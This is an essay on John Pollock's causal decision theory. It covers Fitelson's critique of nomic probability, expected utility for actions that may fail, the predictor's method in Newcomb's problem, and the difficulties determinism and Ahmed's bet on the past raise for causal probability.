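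The philosopher Branden Fitelson answered Pollock's objections to Bayesian epistemology, which uses probabilities to measure how well evidence supports beliefs. He argued that the probability calculus requires a probability of 1 only for tautologies, sentences that are true because of how they use words like "and", "or" and "not". A Bayesian can follow Daniel Garber and treat "A entails B" as a separate sentence with a probability below 1, so an agent can be unsure of harder logical truths. Fitelson conceded that people can also lack justification for believing some tautologies.

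Fitelson pointed out that the uncertainty of a deduced conclusion is never greater than the combined uncertainty of the premises, so a short argument from highly probable premises is fairly safe. That is a good answer for everyday inferences but less reassuring for long ones, since a hundred premises with a probability of 0.99 each guarantee nothing about the conclusion. He also observed that many Bayesians don't equate justification with probability. Neither point shows how an agent with limited computing power could maintain a complete set of degrees of belief.

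Fitelson then criticized the nomic alternative. Pollock's statistical syllogism says that if most Gs would be Fs, then something's being a G is a defeasible reason to believe that it is an F, provided the properties are projectible. Fitelson imagines that Jim tests positive for a disease that affects one man in 10,000. The test gives a wrong result one time in 1,000, whether or not the person has the disease. Because the disease is so rare, about 91% of men who test positive don't have it. The statistical syllogism therefore seems to make Jim's positive result a strong reason to believe that he is healthy. But the probability that he was healthy was 99.99% before the test, so the result is evidence *against* his being healthy.

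This is a fair objection to Pollock's account of reasons, which seems to confuse how probable a belief is with whether a piece of evidence supports it, but it does little to undermine causal probability. A doctor deciding whether to treat Jim needs the probability that he is ill given everything known about him, and both sides put it at about 9%. Fitelson also doubts that proportions among physically possible worlds exist, or that anyone could know them. This matters more for causal probability, because every value of C-PROB ultimately rests on these proportions.

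### Other versions of causal decision theory

Gibbard and Harper weight each outcome by the probability of a counterfactual, PROB(A > O). Pollock could not have used his own conditional in their formula. For example, an agent might be sure that she won't toss a certain fair coin. On Pollock's semantics, the nearest worlds in which she tosses it include some where it lands heads and some where it lands tails. "If she tossed it, it would land heads" is therefore false, and so is the corresponding statement about tails. She should give both statements a probability of zero, so neither outcome of tossing the coin gets any weight. Stalnaker's semantics avoids this problem because it doesn't allow ties for the nearest world. C-PROB avoids it by giving heads and tails a probability of one half each, which doesn't depend on there being a fact about which would have come up.

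In *Nomic Probability and the Foundations of Induction* (1990), Pollock describes another way to use the conditional, a "counterfactual probability" that measures the proportion of the nearest Q-worlds where P is true. This also gives the right answer for the coin. But which worlds are nearest depends on facts about the actual world, including some the agent doesn't know. If she lacks the gene, she also lacks it in the nearest worlds where she smokes, no matter how uncertain she is about it. To make a decision, she would still have to average over the ways the actual world might be.

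Skyrms's theory is the closest to Pollock's. Skyrms divides the possibilities according to factors outside the agent's influence, calculates the probability of each outcome given the action and each combination of factors, and averages these probabilities, weighting each by the unconditional probability of its combination. Pollock's formula has the same logical form, but it uses objective probabilities and replaces "outside the agent's influence", which is already a causal notion, with "predating the action".

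An agent can apply Pollock's definition without first knowing what causes what, because she needs only dates, laws and probabilities. Later events that she can't influence don't need separate treatment, as long as her action is no evidence about them given a complete description of the past. However, Pollock has to rule out backward causation, because his definition holds the past fixed and would ignore any effect an action had on it. Skyrms's version could allow for backward causation, because it holds fixed only what the agent can't influence.

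Lewis's 1981 theory also relies on causation. He averages over dependency hypotheses, which are full accounts of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. Lewis argued that the main versions of causal decision theory are closely related, and in the smoking case they all recommend smoking. Pollock saw the advantage of his own version more in what an agent has to know to apply it than in its verdicts.

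### What the definition takes from the theory of counterfactuals

Pollock's definition of C-PROB uses much of the machinery from his analysis of the conditional P > Q, though not the conditional itself. An A-world-state consists of dated, singular states of affairs and their negations, which resemble the simple facts that his nearest worlds preserve. It must also be nomically consistent with the action, so an agent never considers a past that could accompany her action only if a law were broken. Legal conservatism plays a similar role in his account of counterfactuals.

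Pollock takes a law of nature to be a subjunctive generalization, a statement that any F *would be* a G, including Fs that don't actually exist. Nomic probability is the statistical counterpart and concerns the proportion of possible Fs that would be Gs.

Undercutting has no role in the new definition. Pollock evaluates a counterfactual by starting from everything that actually happened, including events after the time of the antecedent, and deciding which later facts to keep. When he calculates a causal probability, he keeps no later facts and works out their probabilities from the past and the action. This avoids the problem in Tichy's example of Bowser, where the 1981 theory preserved the dog's silence and gave up his health. For an agent who knows that Bowser is healthy, the causal probability that he will yelp if she steps on his tail is 1, because every past she has to consider includes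 his health and none includes his later silence.

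## The value of an action, Newcomb's problem and determinism

An agent can use causal probabilities to work out how good the results would be if it performed a certain action. But agents sometimes fail to do what they choose to do, and in *Thinking about Acting* Pollock argues that the ordinary formula for expected value leaves out this possibility.

### Actions that may fail

Pollock gives the example of a person who can earn $10 by wiggling her left index finger ten minutes from now, or $100 by wiggling her right one. Her right finger is paralysed, and she doesn't know whether the paralysis will have worn off by then. The expected value of wiggling the right finger is $100 however unlikely a recovery is, because the formula includes only what happens if the finger moves. This calculation rests on the mistaken assumption that an agent can perform whatever action it chooses, which Pollock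 calls "action omnipotence".

An obvious fix is to evaluate *trying* instead. If her left finger is sure to work, she should try the right one as long as its chance of moving is above 0.1. Pollock once favoured this fix, but he came to think people can't always try. Someone who has watched a wooden block burn up in an incinerator can't try to paint it red. Her belief that it burned prevents her, so she couldn't try even if the burning was a trick and the block was safe. An agent also decides before it acts, if only by a few seconds, so it can never be certain it will still be able to try.

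Henry Kyburg, a philosopher of probability, suggested to Pollock that we should evaluate the decision. Pollock objected that a decision can have consequences of its own. For example, his deciding to run for Congress might make his wife angry, even though an actual campaign would excite her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden also favours evaluating decisions. The encyclopedia gives the example of a flooded road, where driving through the water would save time, but deciding to drive through it may end with a swamped car. This example doesn't really favour decisions over attempts, because trying to drive through has the same risk.

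Pollock keeps trying as the thing to evaluate and adds the chance of being able to try:

expected utility(A) = PROB(can try A) × [EV(try A/can try A) − EV(do nothing/can try A)]

"Do nothing" here means trying none of the alternatives under consideration. Pollock subtracts its value because some good things will happen whatever the agent does. Suppose you will get $10 in any case. Action A would bring another $10, but there is only a 50% chance that you will be able to try it. Action B would bring another $1, and you can certainly do it. If you multiplied the whole payoff by the chance of being able to try, A would score 0.5 × 20 = 10 and B would score 11, which is the wrong way round. Pollock's formula discounts only the extra money:

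expected utility(A) = 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5

expected utility(B) = 1 × (11 − 10) = 1

The value of doing nothing must also be calculated on the assumption that the agent can try the action. Pollock imagines a penniless person with a one-in-a-million chance of winning a $20 bill in a lottery. One of her options is the pointless act of holding the bill in her hand and turning it around. She can try this only if she has won, so if she tries it she already has $20, whereas doing nothing has an expected value close to zero. The $20 would therefore count toward the value of turning the bill around, unless that act was compared with doing nothing after winning.

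Pollock proves that the formula ranks actions in the same order as the expected values of policies of the form "try A if you can, and otherwise do nothing". This supports the formula, which he admits can look like a patch for particular examples. In the money example, such a policy is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 for A and 11 for B, and subtracting the guaranteed $10 gives 5 and 1 again. However, if you would find out in time whether you could try A, a better policy would be to do A if you can and B if you can't, which is worth $15.50.

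In his 2002 draft, Pollock left the condition "can try A" out of the term for trying. The condition makes no difference with ordinary conditional probabilities, because anyone who tries A can try A. Pollock added it in 2003 when he combined the formula with causal probability. In his example, a player in a war game considers attacking with an aeroplane parked on an undefended airstrip, but the enemy may destroy the plane first. If the plane survives, that is evidence that earlier attacks have crippled the enemy's air force, and so that the new attack will succeed.

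Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the enemy's air force is crippled. If it is, the plane survives with probability 0.9, and the attack then succeeds with probability 0.8. If it isn't, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2.

PROB(can try) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

PROB(crippled/can try) = 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75

C-PROB(success) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

C-PROB(success/can try) = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

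The player should use 0.65, since she will attack only if the plane is still there. Ordinary conditional probability gives this figure automatically, provided that her choice to attack is not further evidence about the enemy. Under causal probability, the action does not change the probabilities of past events, so she has to add the information that the plane survived.

Pollock applies the formula to whole plans, because actions can interfere with one another or achieve a goal only in combination. He requires an agent to keep a good overall plan and improve it when possible, but not to find the best plan, which may not exist.

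### How the predictor predicts

The player in Newcomb's problem can clearly pick up a box, and Pollock's *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* instead examines the arguments for each choice. He thinks that both sides raise considerations that seem relevant, but that attempts to complete their arguments rely on incorrect principles of rational choice. His own, more complete argument for a form of causal decision theory starts from how the predictor makes the prediction.

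Pollock's definition of causal probability shows why the predictor's method would matter. Suppose the predictor scanned the player's brain yesterday, found a trait that usually leads people to take one box, and filled the opaque box accordingly. The trait and the money are both in place before the choice, like the smoking gene. The million therefore has the same causal probability whichever choice the player makes, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

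Now suppose the predictor cheats by having an accomplice under the table remove the million whenever a player reaches for both boxes. Because the player's choice then affects what the box contains, C-PROB favours taking one box, and a causal theorist has no reason to object.

A player who isn't sure about the method should average over the possibilities. Let q be the probability that the predictor cheats in this way and always succeeds. If the predictor is honest, taking one box costs the player $1,000, and if the predictor cheats, it gains her $999,000. The advantage of taking one box is therefore

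q × $999,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

which is positive whenever q is above 0.001. Someone who has even a slight suspicion of trickery should take one box, on causal grounds. This may account for some of the appeal of one-boxing, although it doesn't justify one-boxing in the standard problem, which stipulates that the contents are already fixed.

A committed one-boxer will not accept that the predictor's method settles the matter. She can say that if 90% of the people who take one box find a million in it, it makes no difference to her whether a brain scan or an accomplice is responsible. Information about the method completes the argument for two-boxing only if influence is what counts, which is the point in dispute. The information is more useful against people who accept the causal theory's verdict about smoking but think Newcomb's problem is different. They have to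 explain what is different about a predictor who relies on a trait the player already has.

Ellery Eells applied the tickle defence to Newcomb's problem. If the player knows the beliefs and desires behind her choice, and the predictor relies on these as well, then ordinary conditional probabilities also favour taking both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Lewis and Pollock's 2010 paper for the reply that some agents don't choose on the basis of their beliefs and desires, or don't know what these are, and that decision theory should guide such agents too. Paul Horwich adds that a player may know her beliefs and desires without knowing the mechanism by which they lead to a choice. The predictor may know more about that mechanism than she does, in which case she still learns something from her choice. This seems a strong reply for anyone interested, like Pollock, in agents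 with limited self-knowledge.

### A past that settles the choice

The brain scan is useful to the predictor because something in the player's past helps to produce her choice. If determinism is true, her whole past determines what she will do, which is a serious problem for Pollock's definition.

In a deterministic world, the only A-world-states are the pasts that lead to A, so the weights in C-PROB_A(O) add up to PROB(A) instead of 1. The natural correction is to divide by PROB(A). But each of these pasts W guarantees A, so PROB(W)/PROB(A) equals PROB(W/A), and the corrected average is PROB(O/A), the ordinary conditional probability that Pollock set out to replace.

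The smoking example shows what goes wrong. In the earlier figures, 20% of people have the gene, including 60% of smokers and 10% of people who don't smoke, so 60% of carriers smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. These figures fit a deterministic story in which people's circumstances encourage smoking in 10% of cases, discourage it in 40% and are ordinary in 50%, whether or not they have the gene. Carriers smoke unless their circumstances discourage it, and other people smoke only if their circumstances encourage it.

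| | Encouraging | Ordinary | Discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene | 0.02, smokes | 0.10, smokes | 0.08, abstains |
| No gene | 0.08, smokes | 0.40, abstains | 0.32, abstains |

The pasts that lead to smoking have a total probability of 0.20, of which those with the gene contribute 0.12. Rescaling gives the gene a weight of 0.12/0.20 = 0.6 for smoking and 0.08/0.80 = 0.1 for abstaining. If the probabilities of cancer with and without the gene stay the same, the causal probability of cancer is now 0.5 for smoking and 0.125 for abstaining, as in evidential decision theory. Abstaining would then be the better choice under Pollock's rule, a result he considered clearly wrong.

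For deterministic worlds, Pollock uses only the part of the past that, together with the action, nomically implies the outcome. He calls this a background state. If there are several, he takes the probability that at least one of them holds. If the gene always causes cancer and nothing else does, he counts the gene as the only background state, which gives cancer the right causal probability, 0.2.

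This works only if the laws do not determine who smokes. In the table, everyone who smokes in ordinary circumstances has the gene. Ordinary circumstances and smoking therefore nomically imply the gene, and so cancer. This makes ordinary circumstances a background state for cancer even though they do nothing to cause it. The probability that a person has the gene or is in ordinary circumstances is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.6. But lacking the gene is a background state for *not* getting cancer, with a probability of 0.8, and the two probabilities add up to 1.4. Using less of the past does not solve the problem, because a fact can help to imply an outcome by revealing something about the past.

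Pollock's 2002 version has the same restriction, since its reviewer describes it as averaging over backgrounds consistent with A. The condition that the agent can try doesn't help much here either, although it helped with the aeroplane by excluding pasts in which the player couldn't make the attempt. If "can try to smoke" means that the past and the laws permit trying, then in a deterministic world it is true only of people who do try, and conditioning on it gives the evidential answer again. If it means only that the person has cigarettes and knows how to light one, it is true of many people whose past will lead them to abstain, and the weights still don't add up to 1.

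Suppose that every past left each person at least a one-in-a-billion chance of smoking and of abstaining. All pasts would then be consistent with both actions, the weights would add up to 1, and C-PROB would recommend smoking. Without that tiny chance, the rescaled formula recommends abstaining. It is hard to believe that the rational choice depends on so small a chance. This suggests that the fault lies in requiring nomic consistency, and that the idea of holding the past fixed may be sound.

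Pollock's informal picture, in which the agent inserts the action into the world and follows the changes forward, doesn't need that requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Hitchcock holds that an agent should pretend her act is free of causal influence. On this approach the gene keeps its weight of 0.2 for both actions. But the agent must then consider combinations that the laws rule out, such as a carrier who smokes in discouraging circumstances. She has to ignore the laws that connect her act to its causes while relying on those that connect it to its effects. Pollock might be able to separate the two by the dates of the events they connect, without using the notion of a cause, but he would have to give up legal conservatism for the act itself.

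### Betting on the past

The same difficulty affects other causal theories. Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* presents it through an agent, Suzie, who chooses between two bets on a proposition P. P is the proposition that the state of the world yesterday was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now. Suzie believes that she is free to take either bet and that the past determines which one she takes.

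| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

If Suzie takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. Yet Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, and P is about yesterday, which she can't change. Ahmed believes that causal decision theory therefore recommends Bet 1.

Pollock's theory gives two answers in Ahmed's case. His stipulation about states that predate an action leaves P with its ordinary probability p. Bet 1 then has an expected value of 11p − 1 and Bet 2 has an expected value of 11p − 10, so Bet 1 is better. But if Suzie averages over A-world-states, she evaluates Bet 1 using only pasts in which P is false and Bet 2 using only pasts in which P is true, so Bet 2 is better. The two methods agree when the past leaves the act open.

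Gibbard and Harper's theory, which weights outcomes by PROB(A > O), would recommend Bet 2 if it used Pollock's counterfactual. Taking Bet 2 nomically implies P, so on his analysis P would be true if Suzie took Bet 2. Most people will think this is the right advice. But if the laws guarantee that Newcomb's predictor is correct, then taking one box nomically implies that the million is there, and the theory recommends taking one box.

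With a less reliable connection, the theory may give no useful advice. Suppose again that the gene alone causes cancer, and that someone in the table above lacks the gene and abstains in ordinary circumstances. She would smoke only if she had the gene or her circumstances encouraged smoking. Neither change includes the other, so on Pollock's semantics, if she smoked, she might have the gene and she might not. "If she smoked, she would get cancer" and "if she smoked, she would not get cancer" are therefore both false, as in the case of the untossed coin, even though nothing here happens by chance.

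Lewis's approach allows a small breach of law to keep the past as it was, so it supports two-boxing even with this predictor. It also leads to Bet 1. It has trouble with bets on the laws, because an agent who is sure of a deterministic law may have to say that it would have been false if she had acted differently. Adam Elga argues more generally that no way of supposing an act can both give the intuitively correct answer in a bet about the laws and recommend two boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws.

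One response from causal theorists is Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, which defends the theory against Ahmed and Elga. It emphasises that laws can act as predictors and that the value of an option can depend on what the agent expects to do. Gibbard and Harper's example of this dependence is a man who will meet Death at midnight in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death predicts his movements well, so as soon as the man decides on one city he has reason to prefer the other. Suzie's expectations make no such difference, since on the causal theory Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 however confident she becomes that she will take Bet 2. A defender of the theory has to explain why she should ignore that difference, or accept Bet 1 and argue that its certain loss is no worse a problem for the theory than the two-boxer's smaller winnings. The second option is harder to defend here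 than in the usual Newcomb problem, because the predictor there could have made a mistake, whereas no past that obeys the laws would let Suzie win $10.

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, describe growing pressure to give up either the claim that rational agents face choices even when they take determinism seriously or the claim that they follow causal decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists their proposal and their 2023 paper among several amendments to the theory. The 2023 paper defends a "law-abiding" causal decision theory, which holds the laws fixed when an agent considers what would happen if she acted differently. Pollock's account of counterfactuals had held the laws fixed since 1976. The drawback is that if determinism is true, the past would have been different too, and a theorist who wants to take both boxes still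 needs a reason to think the prediction would have been the same.
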